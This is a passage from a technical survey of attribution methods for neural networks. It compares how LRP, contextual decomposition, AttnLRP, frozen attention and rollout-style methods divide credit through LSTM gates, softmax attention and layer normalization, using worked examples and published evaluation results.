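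Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add an argument from deep Taylor decomposition. They model the product's score as σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s) times a constant, where z_g and z_s are the inputs to the gate and the signal. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the score is zero only where z_s = 0. The nearest such point has the same z_g, so the gate receives none of the score. The result is exact if the signal is linear and approximate with tanh.

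When LRP applies this rule to the memory update at every time step, each word's stored content gets a score proportional to the term eⱼ from cell decomposition, which includes the product of all later forget gates. LRP then continues through the candidate to the previous output state, so an earlier word can receive credit for changing the content stored at a later one, but not for opening or closing a gate.

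Giving the whole score to the signal ignores the gate's contribution, which is the argument for splitting the score equally between them. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a modified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the reward in a simple game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network learned to store the moneybag pickup and use it to open the input gate for later coins. When the signal received the whole score, the moneybag scored zero, although no coin would have counted without it. With the equal split, the moneybag and the moves that led to it also received scores. They show this only for individual game sequences, but the moneybag's zero score follows directly from the rule that gives gates nothing.

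The equal split is also justified in theory when both factors of a product have a baseline of zero, because it is then the Shapley value. But a sigmoid gate with no input has a value of 0.5. The early version of DeepLIFT by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues allows for nonzero baselines by halving only the part of the product that depends on both changes. If a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and a signal rises from 0 to 2, the signal gets 1.4 of the total change of 1.8 and the gate gets 0.4. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the 2017 version of DeepLIFT dropped the rule and left recurrent networks as an open question.

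Another rule divides the product's score between the gate and the signal in proportion to their values. If the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.8, their sum is 0.1, so the gate gets 9 times the product's score and the signal gets −8 times. The network never adds these two numbers, and it's hard to see why their sum should matter.

### What LRP and CD can each answer

An LRP backward pass scores every source for one target, whereas a CD forward pass scores one source for every target. To score each word of a 20-word sentence for one class, LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, and CD needs 20 forward passes. To score one phrase for many classes, CD needs only one pass, because its β vector gives a score for every logit, while LRP needs a backward pass for each class. LRP also scores all the internal neurons. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019)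 used these scores to rank the attention heads of a translation model.

Like integrated gradients, LRP doesn't give a phrase its own score, so it can't measure interactions as CD does. In the small network, CD's rules for convolutional networks give x₁ a score of 7.6, x₂ a score of −1 and the pair a score of 3, so the interaction is −3.6. The interaction is negative largely because x₂ can lower h₁ only if x₁ has activated h₁.

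LRP's word scores respond to context. In their 2019 evaluation, Arras and colleagues averaged the scores over 213 phrases like "not good" that an LSTM had classified as negative. The average score towards the negative class was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. A reader can see from these scores that the negation decided the outcome, but not how much of its 2.5 it would have contributed without the positive word.

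### The direct comparison on LSTMs

The same evaluation compared CD with four versions of LRP, with gradient times input and with occlusion. It used the subtraction task on which CD failed, where the ideal correlations are 1 and −1, and a five-class sentiment LSTM tested on 1,849 movie-review sentences. In the sentiment test, Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from each sentence. They removed the words with the highest scores for the true class if the network had classified the sentence correctly, and those with the lowest scores if it had not. They then measured how far accuracy fell or rose, respectively, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and occlusion based on probabilities is 100.

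| Method | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share of score on the two numbers | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, equal split | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, proportional to absolute values | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% | −1 | −1 |
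| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion, based on logits | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 96 | 50 |
| CD | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 92 | 36 |

Only LRP with the signal-take-all rule did well on all the tests. CD was about as good at finding supporting words, given that those results varied by up to 16 points, but it was weaker on opposing words. Occlusion probably did badly on subtraction because of how the test was set up. The network had been trained only on inputs with two marked numbers, so removing one produced an input unlike any in its training data. Gradient times input solved the arithmetic but was clearly worse than LRP on real sentences, so the two methods do differ in LSTMs.

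Two of LRP's inventors, Müller and Samek, took part in this evaluation, and Arras had proposed the winning rule. Arras and colleagues cite some outside support, a 2018 study by Poerner, Schütze and Roth in which LRP and DeepLIFT, both with the signal-take-all rule, did best on a grammatical task. That study did not include CD.

The arithmetic task also suits the winning rule. With a single memory cell, the numbers have to pass through the candidate while the gates only select them, and any credit given for the selection counts as an error by design. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that the rule's results got worse when they gave the LSTM more memory cells, and suspect that the gates had begun to carry the numbers too. The equal split failed on standard LSTMs but found the moneybag, so neither rule is right for every network. The better rule for a given LSTM depends on whether its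 gates carry information of their own. Attribution scores can't reveal this, because computing them already requires assuming an answer.

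## The softmax and the value product in attention layers

Like an LSTM's gating, attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, but its products are harder to attribute. A head's output is Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where the weight αⱼ acts as a gate on the value vⱼ. The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so one can increase only if others decrease, whereas an LSTM's gates can all be open at once. The softmax also gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n, rather than zero, when all the query-key scores are zero.

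For example, a head might read only two tokens, A and B, with a query that comes from a third. The attention logits, which measure how well the query matches each key, are 2 for A and 0 for B, so the softmax gives A a weight of 0.881 and B a weight of 0.119. For simplicity, the values here are single numbers, 1 for A and 4 for B. The output is then 0.881·1 + 0.119·4 ≈ 1.358.

Masking B leaves A with all the attention, so the output falls to 1 and B's leave-one-out score is 0.358. Masking A raises the output to 4, so A scores −2.642 even though its value is positive. A keeps the output low by drawing attention away from B. (All figures for this head are calculations from the published equations, not results from the papers.)

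### Splitting the softmax

Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended contextual decomposition (CD) to a language model that combines LSTMs with a single attention head. If β and γ are the two parts of the attention logits, their rule for the softmax is

β′ = softmax(β)

γ′ = softmax(β + γ) − softmax(β)

This rule has the same form as the ReLU rule for convolutional networks and likewise keeps γ out of β at this step. But it treats β and γ unequally. The weights in softmax(β) and the true weights each sum to 1, so the entries of γ′ always sum to zero. The rule therefore assigns the full attention total to β, and γ can only move weight from one token to another.

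Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, use the same softmax rule in contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T). They split the query q, the key k and the value v with the linear rule from convolutional networks. The head then takes three more steps, and at each one γ is the true result minus β:

1. Attention logits: β_logit = β_q·β_k / √d
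2. Attention weights: β_weight = softmax(β_logit)
3. Output: β_out = the sum over tokens of β_weight · β_v

In models that generate text, a mask hides later tokens before each softmax.

Suppose the phrase is token B. The query comes from outside the phrase, so β_q is zero. The query's bias doesn't change this, because a part of size zero gets no share of the bias. Both of β's attention logits are then 0, so the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5. The phrase receives 2, which is half of B's value, although B's actual weight in the head is only 0.119. This contribution is larger than the head's whole output, so γ is negative, at −0.642.

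One argument for this result is that evenly spread attention is a default much like a bias, and the original CD attributes the product of a phrase and a bias to the phrase. On this view, B would contribute half of its value with evenly spread attention, and the rest of the input reduces that contribution by shifting attention towards A.

However, this default depends on the number of tokens, and is 0.05 in a 20-token sentence. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the phrase and copies it to another position, CD-T credits the phrase with 0.05 of its value, and the other 0.85 goes to γ. Attention heads are well suited to finding and copying tokens, but the score would miss most of the phrase's contribution here.

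The effect is this clean only in the first layer, because in later layers tokens outside the phrase have already received some information from it, so their β_q is no longer zero. The published equations are not enough to determine how large the distortion is in a trained network with many layers. When Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximations, this means only that β + γ equals the true activation, as it would under any other split.

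### Freezing the attention weights

A simpler option is to treat the attention weights as constants. The head is then linear in its values, and the split is immediate:

β_out = Σⱼ αⱼ · β_v for token j

γ_out = Σⱼ αⱼ · γ_v for token j

An earlier version of CD-T worked this way. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* that they could have split the weights too, but found that splitting only the values was easier to implement and gave reliable results. In the example, B receives 0.119·4 = 0.477 and A receives 0.881, which sum to the output.

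This is the attention version of two rules for LSTMs: the "inside" setting of generalized CD and the LRP rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, adopted frozen attention for LRP because gradient times input does not conserve the score in an attention head. They show for a simplified head that the input scores sum to the output's score plus an error term, which is twice a covariance between the attention logits and the values. The logits and values usually covary somewhat because both come from the same tokens. The factor of two appears because the query and the key are each credited with the full effect of their product. In the example, the covariance is −0.630, so the scores from gradient times input sum to 1.358 − 1.260 = 0.098, a small fraction of the output. Freezing the attention weights removes the error term.

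Ali and colleagues then apply LRP's basic rule for linear layers, with the attention weights in place of learned ones. In practice this takes one small change to the code. The programmer marks the attention weights as constants, so that no gradient flows through them, and computes gradient times input as usual. (They treat the divisor in layer normalization similarly.)

The drawback of freezing attention is that the query and keys get no score. The query does affect the output in the example, since setting it to zero would make attention even and raise the output to 2.5. Frozen attention also gives A a score of 0.881, even though masking A would raise the output by 2.642. Like the moneybag in the LSTM game, a token that only directs attention gets no credit for it.

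### Tests of CD-T's word and phrase scores

Hsu and colleagues tested the frozen version of CD-T on two BERT models. One classified movie reviews from SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and the other sorted news articles from AGNews into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The researchers scored words and phrases in the validation data and listed the highest-scoring ones. On SST-2, the positive list included "fun" and "a deep and meaningful film", and the negative list included "awful" and "the movie fails". Every listed phrase had the right sentiment, and the AGNews phrases matched their topics.

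These lists show that the most extreme scores are sensible. They are a weak test of faithfulness, since a linear model that ignored word order would probably produce similar lists. They also leave out ordinary phrases with moderate scores, where mistakes would be harder to see.

Hsu and colleagues also ran a study with eleven graduate students who had done research in machine learning. As in the earlier study of hierarchical CD, the students used explanations to tell an accurate model from a weakened copy. Hsu and colleagues made the copies by shuffling some of the weights. Shuffling 5% reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 92.4% to 60.9%, and shuffling 10% reduced accuracy on AGNews from 95.1% to 66.7%.

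The students did better with CD-T than with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, or SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. With LIME and SHAP, they did about as well as guessing, or slightly worse. Integrated gradients helped them as much as CD-T on SST-2 and more on AGNews. When students ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the model, CD-T had an average rank of 2.1, where 1 was best, and integrated gradients was level or close behind.

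Each student made 24 comparisons, giving 33 answers for each method on each dataset, so modest differences could easily be due to chance. The task was also probably easier than in the earlier study, because the weakened SST-2 model was close to guessing, while the earlier study's weakened SST model was much more accurate. The results suggest that frozen attention preserves some useful information about a transformer, but they are not evidence for the later softmax rule, which Hsu, Zhou and colleagues evaluated on circuits.

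### AttnLRP: sending part of the score through the weights

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that treating attention weights as constants ignores half of the mechanism. A head's output is a sum of products αⱼvⱼ of a weight and a value. Their version of LRP first divides the head's score among these products in proportion to each one's contribution to the sum. It then splits each product's share equally between the weight and the value, a rule already tried on LSTMs. They justify the equal split with the Shapley value for a baseline of zero.

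The half that goes to the weights still has to pass through the softmax. If sᵢ is an attention logit, αᵢ the resulting weight and R the score that each has received, the rule is

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · ( R(αᵢ) − αᵢ · Σⱼ R(αⱼ) )

The term in brackets compares the score that a weight received with its proportional share of the total. If token i has 30% of the attention but its weight received 40% of the score, the term is positive. The rule follows from a first-order Taylor approximation of the softmax at the actual input. It assigns the remainder to a "virtual bias" and doesn't propagate it further. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax needs this bias because each of its n outputs is 1/n even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output can't be attributed to any input.

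Take the output of the example head, 1.358, as the score to explain:

1. The two terms of the sum are 0.881 for A and 0.477 for B. Half of each goes to the value, giving 0.440 and 0.238, and the same amounts go to the weights.
2. The weights have received 0.679 in total. A's proportional share of this is 0.881·0.679 = 0.598, but its weight received only 0.440, a shortfall of 0.157. Multiplied by A's attention logit of 2, this gives a score of −0.315.
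3. B's attention logit is 0, so it scores 0.
4. A's attention logit is a product of the query and A's key, which receive −0.157 each.
5. The remaining 0.994 goes to the virtual bias.

A's total is 0.440 − 0.157 = 0.283. The negative scores have the correct sign because a stronger match between the query and A would lower the output, an effect that frozen attention cannot capture.

The virtual bias has absorbed 73% of the score, and it can also absorb score that clearly belongs to a value. In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the head passes its value on unchanged. Yet AttnLRP gives the value only half of the score, and the other half goes through the weight to the virtual bias.

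The two arguments behind the method also assume different neutral values for an attention weight. Splitting the product equally assumes zero, while the argument for the virtual bias assumes 1/n. With a baseline of 1/n, the Shapley value would usually not be an equal split.

The virtual bias does keep the scores numerically stable. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced the softmax to conserve the score, either by spreading the leftover score equally over the attention logits or by passing each weight's score to its own logit. An attention logit near zero can then receive a sizeable score, which the next rule divides by a number near zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried both variants on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a question about an article on Mount Everest. The scores reached around 10¹⁵, and the heat maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and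 with frozen attention, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

In the same example, which is a single passage, AttnLRP gave the token with the correct answer the highest score, while frozen attention focused on the marker at the start of the text and highlighted more irrelevant words. For standard image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found so little difference between the two methods that they recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters.

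AttnLRP also scores everything inside the network, including queries and keys. In one demonstration, Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a feed-forward neuron that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly activated another that AttnLRP had linked to sweets. The model then wrote that ice bears live in the treats of the candy store. The neurons clearly affect the output, but strongly activating the neuron for sweets might have had this effect even if the first neuron had played no part in the original answer.

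### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

AttnLRP looks complicated to implement, but in their 2025 comparison Arras and colleagues prove that it is a small modification of gradient times input. They replace each product a·b in the network with

½·a·b + [½·a·b]

where the brackets mark a quantity that the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of the product doesn't change, but the gradient of each factor is halved, and so is its score. The softmax needs no modification at all, because AttnLRP's rule for it is exactly gradient times input.

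In an attention head, plain gradient times input uses the full gradient everywhere, frozen attention blocks it at the attention weights, and AttnLRP halves it at every product. Under AttnLRP, a score that passes through the weights is therefore halved twice, once at the product of weight and value and once at the product of query and key, which leaves a quarter of the score that gradient times input gives. In the example, this reduces the query's score from −0.630 to −0.157.

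| Method | A | B | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T with split softmax, one source at a time | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.500 |
| Frozen attention | 0.881 | 0.477 | 0 | 1.358 |
| Gradient times input | 0.251 | 0.477 | −0.630 | 0.098 |
| AttnLRP | 0.283 | 0.238 | −0.157 | 0.364 |
| Leave-one-out, by masking | −2.642 | 0.358 | – | – |

None of the four methods gives A a negative score. The two that use gradients through the softmax detect that A's match lowers the output, but they measure only the effect of a small change in that match, whereas masking removes A altogether.

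The new implementation is also faster than Achtibat and colleagues' original software, which computes the scores explicitly at every layer. It took a little over half as long on BERT and about two thirds as long on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

### The leave-one-out critique

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to AttnLRP. One is that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function receive the same explanation.

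Their example is the product x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. If the network first computes x₁·x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, splitting the score equally between the two factors at each step gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it first computes x₂·x₃, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in either order, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

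To test this in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention. The output is then a plain product of queries, keys and values, and (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV). They built two networks with the same weights, one for each order of multiplication, which classified images of digits with 85% accuracy. They then compared the pixel scores:

| Method | Correlation between the two networks | Correlation with leave-one-out in each network |
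|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 in both |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 in both |

The violation is real, but a method can satisfy the requirement and still disagree with leave-one-out, as integrated gradients does. The experiment also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary transformers, as You and colleagues acknowledge. In those models, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents reordering them.

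Still, the example shows that the shares are somewhat arbitrary. AttnLRP gives the value half of the product and the query and key a quarter each only because the value is multiplied in last. Achtibat and colleagues' own formula for a product of three factors, applied in one step, would give each a third. Frozen attention avoids this problem if it always treats the value as the signal, since the value then receives everything in either order.

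The other objection concerns the softmax. You et al. masked one token at a time in reviews from SST and IMDB, a collection of longer movie reviews, and recorded how much BERT's logit for its predicted class changed. For each review, they correlated these changes with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations across reviews.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-attention LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
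| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the values. LRP with frozen attention performs much better on SST, but the two versions of LRP perform almost equally well on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because the words in longer reviews are more correlated with one another.

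You et al. also froze attention in only some of BERT's 12 layers and used AttnLRP in the others. On SST, freezing the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all of them, while freezing the first six gave only 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, however, freezing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from freezing roughly the first two thirds of the network. Freezing the middle layers helps on both datasets, but the SST result for the last layers doesn't hold on IMDB.

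You and colleagues attribute the gap on SST to the softmax rule. They argue that a linear approximation fails when attention is spread evenly over several strong matches, because removing one of them has a large effect that the slope doesn't reflect. That is plausible, but freezing the attention, as they do in their comparison, both removes the softmax rule and gives each value its full score instead of half. In a network with skip connections, halving the score in every head changes how much the heads count compared with the direct path. Halving the values' scores without passing anything through the softmax could separate the two causes.

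It's also debatable how much agreement with leave-one-out should count. For x₁·x₂·x₃, the leave-one-out scores sum to 72 but the output is only 24, so no method whose scores must sum to the output can match them. Masking a token may also produce an input unlike any in the training data, as You and colleagues note. When they removed tokens cumulatively in order of score, AttnLRP did slightly better than frozen attention on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75), so the large gap on SST depends on the choice of test. On the grammatical task that Arras and colleagues used, AttnLRP was better than frozen attention for BERT and Llama 3 but worse for GPT-2.

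The critique makes it hard to treat AttnLRP as a general improvement on frozen attention. Frozen attention looks like the better choice for estimating what would happen if a single word were missing from a short review. It can't explain why a head attended where it did, though, because it gives the queries and keys no score. You et al. suggest a rule that treats a whole attention block as one operation, which might avoid both of their objections, but they leave its development to future work.

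### Steering a model with its own scores

Researchers have also begun to use AttnLRP to change what a model does. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images or sounds. These models sometimes describe things that aren't there, and many researchers suspect that they rely too much on the text. AttnLRP can measure this reliance because images and sounds also enter the model as tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the image tokens received only 10% of the total score in a sample of 100 questions.

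Allouche and Keshet's method, LIME (unrelated to the explanation method of the same name), is meant to raise that share while the model is answering. Before the model generates each token, the method slightly adjusts the keys and values in all layers so that image or audio tokens receive more of the score. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The method discards the adjustments after each token, and the model's weights never change.

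The image tokens' share of the score in LLaVA-1.5 rose from 10% to 17%. This isn't surprising, since the method optimizes for it. The effect on the answers is better evidence:

| Test of LLaVA-1.5 | Original | With adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers about whether an object is in a photograph | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| Sentences in image descriptions that mention an object that isn't there | 52.0% | 42.7% |
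| Objects in the image that the descriptions mention | 75.2% | 72.0% |

The best competing method reached 87.0% on the yes-or-no questions. The descriptions became more accurate partly by leaving more out, although two other image models made fewer errors and mentioned more of the objects. Audio models also improved.

The fraction of the image tokens' score that fell on the object in question also rose, from 27% to 35%, although the method had no information about where the object was. This suggests that AttnLRP's scores track something the model uses. It doesn't settle how to divide credit in attention, because steering requires only that raising the scores makes the model use the image more, which could happen even if the scores' proportions were wrong.

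## Normalization, skip connections and many stacked layers

A head's output passes through normalization, feed-forward blocks and often dozens of further layers before it affects a logit. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation σ. Since σ depends on every entry, splitting the result between β and γ requires choosing which vector's σ to use.

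Many convolutional networks avoid this problem because they use batch normalization. As *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) explains, batch normalization applies statistics stored during training, so at test time it divides by a fixed number. Layer normalization instead computes σ from each input.

### Whose standard deviation?

Kersten and colleagues normalize β by itself and leave the rest to γ. With δ for the learned shift, their rule is

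β′ = LN(β) − δ

γ′ = LN(β + γ) − LN(β) + δ

Ali and colleagues compute σ from the whole vector and then treat it as a constant. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a constant are both linear, so β and γ pass through separately, each divided by the same σ.

The two rules can give very different results. For example, if β = (0.01, 0, −0.01) and γ = (1, −2, 1), with no learned scale or shift, the whole vector is (1.01, −2, 0.99). Its σ is about 1.41, while the σ of β alone is about 0.008.

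| Rule | β′ | γ′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize β alone | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (−0.51, −1.41, 1.92) | (0.71, −1.41, 0.70) |
| Constant σ | (0.007, 0, −0.007) | (0.707, −1.414, 0.707) | (0.71, −1.41, 0.70) |

If β is normalized alone, a source that supplied less than 1% of the vector ends up nearly as large as the whole vector. Making β a hundred times larger would give the same result, so the rule discards all information about how much the source contributed. This matters most at tokens outside the phrase, because attention may pass them only a trace of the phrase, which the next normalization then scales up to full size.

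Kersten and colleagues chose the rule to keep γ out of β, as they did with the softmax. The rule describes what the layer would output if the vector contained only the phrase's contribution, which is a coherent hypothetical but never occurs in the network.

In the example, the rules give β the same direction but different lengths. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves more generally that, apart from a fixed linear change, layer normalization preserves a feature's direction and divides its size by the σ of the whole vector. Treating σ as constant therefore describes what happened to β in the actual run.

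Holding σ constant does not show what the layer would output without β. If β is (10, 0, −10) and γ is still (1, −2, 1), σ rises to about 8.3 and γ's part of the output shrinks to (0.12, −0.24, 0.12). Without β, the layer would have output (0.71, −1.41, 0.71). β therefore shrinks the rest of the vector by a factor of almost six, but constant σ attributes none of this effect to β. Frozen attention similarly omits the effect of tokens that only redirect attention. Constant σ is safest when β is a small part of the vector.

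The papers on contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) give no rule for normalization. Hsu and colleagues describe attention as the only part of a transformer that earlier work on CD had left open, but the LSTM and convolutional rules they cite don't cover layer normalization either. Readers have to check the code released with the paper to find out which σ CD-T uses. The omission matters because the two rules above differ by a factor of 173 on the same β.

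Another option is to remove layer normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* calls treating σ as constant "an imperfect approximation" and provides versions of GPT-2, in all four sizes, fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. Attribution in these models needs no rule for the layer, but the scores explain the fine-tuned model. Applying them to the original model assumes that it works the same way.

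### Why gradient times input collapses

Plain gradient times input makes no assumption about σ, but it loses almost the entire score at this layer. Ali and colleagues prove that, for an input x and output y,

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

where R is the score and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 2 and ε = 0.00001, the inputs together keep 0.0005% of the output's score.

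If every entry of x doubles, σ doubles and the output stays the same. Gradient times input, summed over the entries, is the slope of the output as the whole vector is scaled up, so the sum is zero. Single entries can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel. Treating σ as a constant restores the slope and, like freezing attention, takes one change to the code.

Ali and colleagues checked this on two trained transformers, one for movie reviews and one for handwritten digits cut into irregular patches. With both attention weights and σ held constant, the input scores summed to the model's output, apart from small losses to biases. The scores from plain gradient times input did not, and on the digits their sums moved in almost the opposite direction to the outputs.

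They then tested how well the scores rank the inputs. For text, they started from a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the real words, highest score first. They averaged the probability of the correct class over these steps, so a good ranking is one that raises the probability early. The table shows four of the nine datasets. The last column is for a graph transformer that predicts whether a molecule inhibits a certain enzyme.

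| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotions in tweets | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Constant attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Constant σ only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalization rule, although people usually discuss this method as a way of handling attention. Averaged over the nine datasets, treating only σ as constant achieves 89% of the gain from using both rules, while treating only attention as constant achieves about 16%.

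Holding the attention weights constant matters more in a second test, which removes words in order of absolute score, smallest first, and measures how much the logits change. On SST-2, this error falls from 2.10 with gradient times input to 1.78 with constant σ and 1.56 with both σ and the attention weights constant. All these tests use sentences full of placeholders, which the model rarely or never saw in training.

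Ali and colleagues also used the scores to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on SST-2. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that contributed most to positive predictions included "lee", "barry" and "coen", and those that contributed most to negative predictions included "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro". Ali and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards common Western male names. But SST-2 consists of movie reviews, and some of these names belong to well-known directors and actors, so the model may have learned to associate the names with critics' opinions of their films.

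### The dispute over attention weights

Before these rules existed, people explained transformers by looking at their attention weights. The model already computes these weights for every prediction, they are positive and sum to 1, and a heat map of them often looks sensible.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights in LSTMs with gradient times input and leave-one-out, found only weak correlations, and concluded that the weights don't explain the predictions. Many replies followed, and some researchers began to cite higher agreement with such methods as evidence that their own version of attention was more faithful.

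Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, question the test rather than the conclusion. They used several methods to rank the words in 500 examples from each of five datasets, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For DistilBERT, attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, agreed poorly with every other method, with τ between 0.05 and 0.27. The other methods also agreed poorly with each other. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, LIME and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.003. Only closely related methods, such as integrated gradients and a SHAP variant built on it, reached a τ of around 0.5.

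If disagreement with DeepLIFT disqualifies attention, it also disqualifies LIME. Neely and colleagues are right that agreement can't serve as a test when nobody knows which method is correct. They propose having people judge whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but this could count against a correct explanation when the model relies on clues that people find odd.

Better reasons to distrust raw attention weights follow from the arithmetic. A weight does not reflect the value vector it multiplies, and it is the same whichever class is being explained. After the first layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone.

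Some work tries to justify attention as an explanation using game theory. According to Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, attention weights provably can't be Shapley values, but attention flow can. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes, with the weights as capacities, and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. However, these are Shapley values of a game whose payoff is the flow, and nothing guarantees that the flow resembles the logit. In Ali and colleagues' tests on SST-2, attention flow scored 0.711, against 0.713 for rollout, and it was too slow to run on most of the datasets.

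### Multiplying contributions across layers

A better method has to settle how much each token contributes within a layer and how those contributions combine across layers.

**Value-weighted norms** address the first point. In *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) replaced the weight αⱼ with the length of αⱼvⱼ, the vector that the token adds. In the head from the softmax example, A has 7.4 times the attention of B but contributes only 1.8 times as much, because B's value is larger. In BERT, they found that separator tokens often receive high weights but have very short value vectors, so attending to them adds almost nothing. In 2021, they added the skip connection and layer normalization to the analysis, with σ held constant. They found that attention has a fairly small effect compared with the skip connection, which carries each token's own vector forward.

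**Attention rollout** addresses the second point. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention matrix A over a layer's heads, mix it equally with the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiply the layers together:

rollout = (½A_L + ½I) · … · (½A₂ + ½I) · (½A₁ + ½I)

Rollout's equal weighting of attention and the skip connection is arbitrary. Over 12 layers, it gives the path that uses only skip connections a share of 0.5¹², or about 0.02%. If attention supplied a fifth of each layer's output, that share would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. Rollout therefore tends to spread credit over other tokens more than the network spreads information.

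**Gradient-weighted attention** makes the scores depend on the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two versions in 2021. The more general one multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads to give a matrix Ā for each layer. The running scores R start as the identity matrix, and each layer updates them to R + ĀR. Values and feed-forward blocks affect the result only through the gradient, and the scores cannot show that a token is evidence against a class.

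The other version uses LRP scores instead of the raw weights. Arras and colleagues object that its rules don't conserve the score inside attention and that it restores the total afterwards by rescaling.

Ali and colleagues included rollout and the general gradient-weighted version in their restoration test:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Hateful tweets | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.324 |
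| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.659 | 0.358 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.762 | 0.426 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 | 0.942 |
| LRP, constant attention and σ | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.948 |

On these four datasets, gradient-weighted attention does clearly better than rollout but still does worse than plain gradient times input, even though gradient times input collapses at every normalization. On the digits, both attention methods spread their scores over the background.

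Eggen and colleagues compute Shapley values from a similar matrix, averaged over all layers and heads. In their simplest version, the worth of a group of tokens is the sum of the entries that link them to the token used for classification. Because a sum has no interactions, each token's Shapley value is just its own entry. Their other versions involve pairs of tokens.

**ALTI** (Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but measures each layer's contributions better. A vector's length says nothing about whether it helped to produce the output. Suppose token A adds (3, 1) to a position and token B adds (−1, 0), giving (2, 1). By length, B has 24% of the influence, although it pushed against the result. ALTI compares each added vector t with the output y by summing absolute differences, and scores it as

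max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t‖₁)

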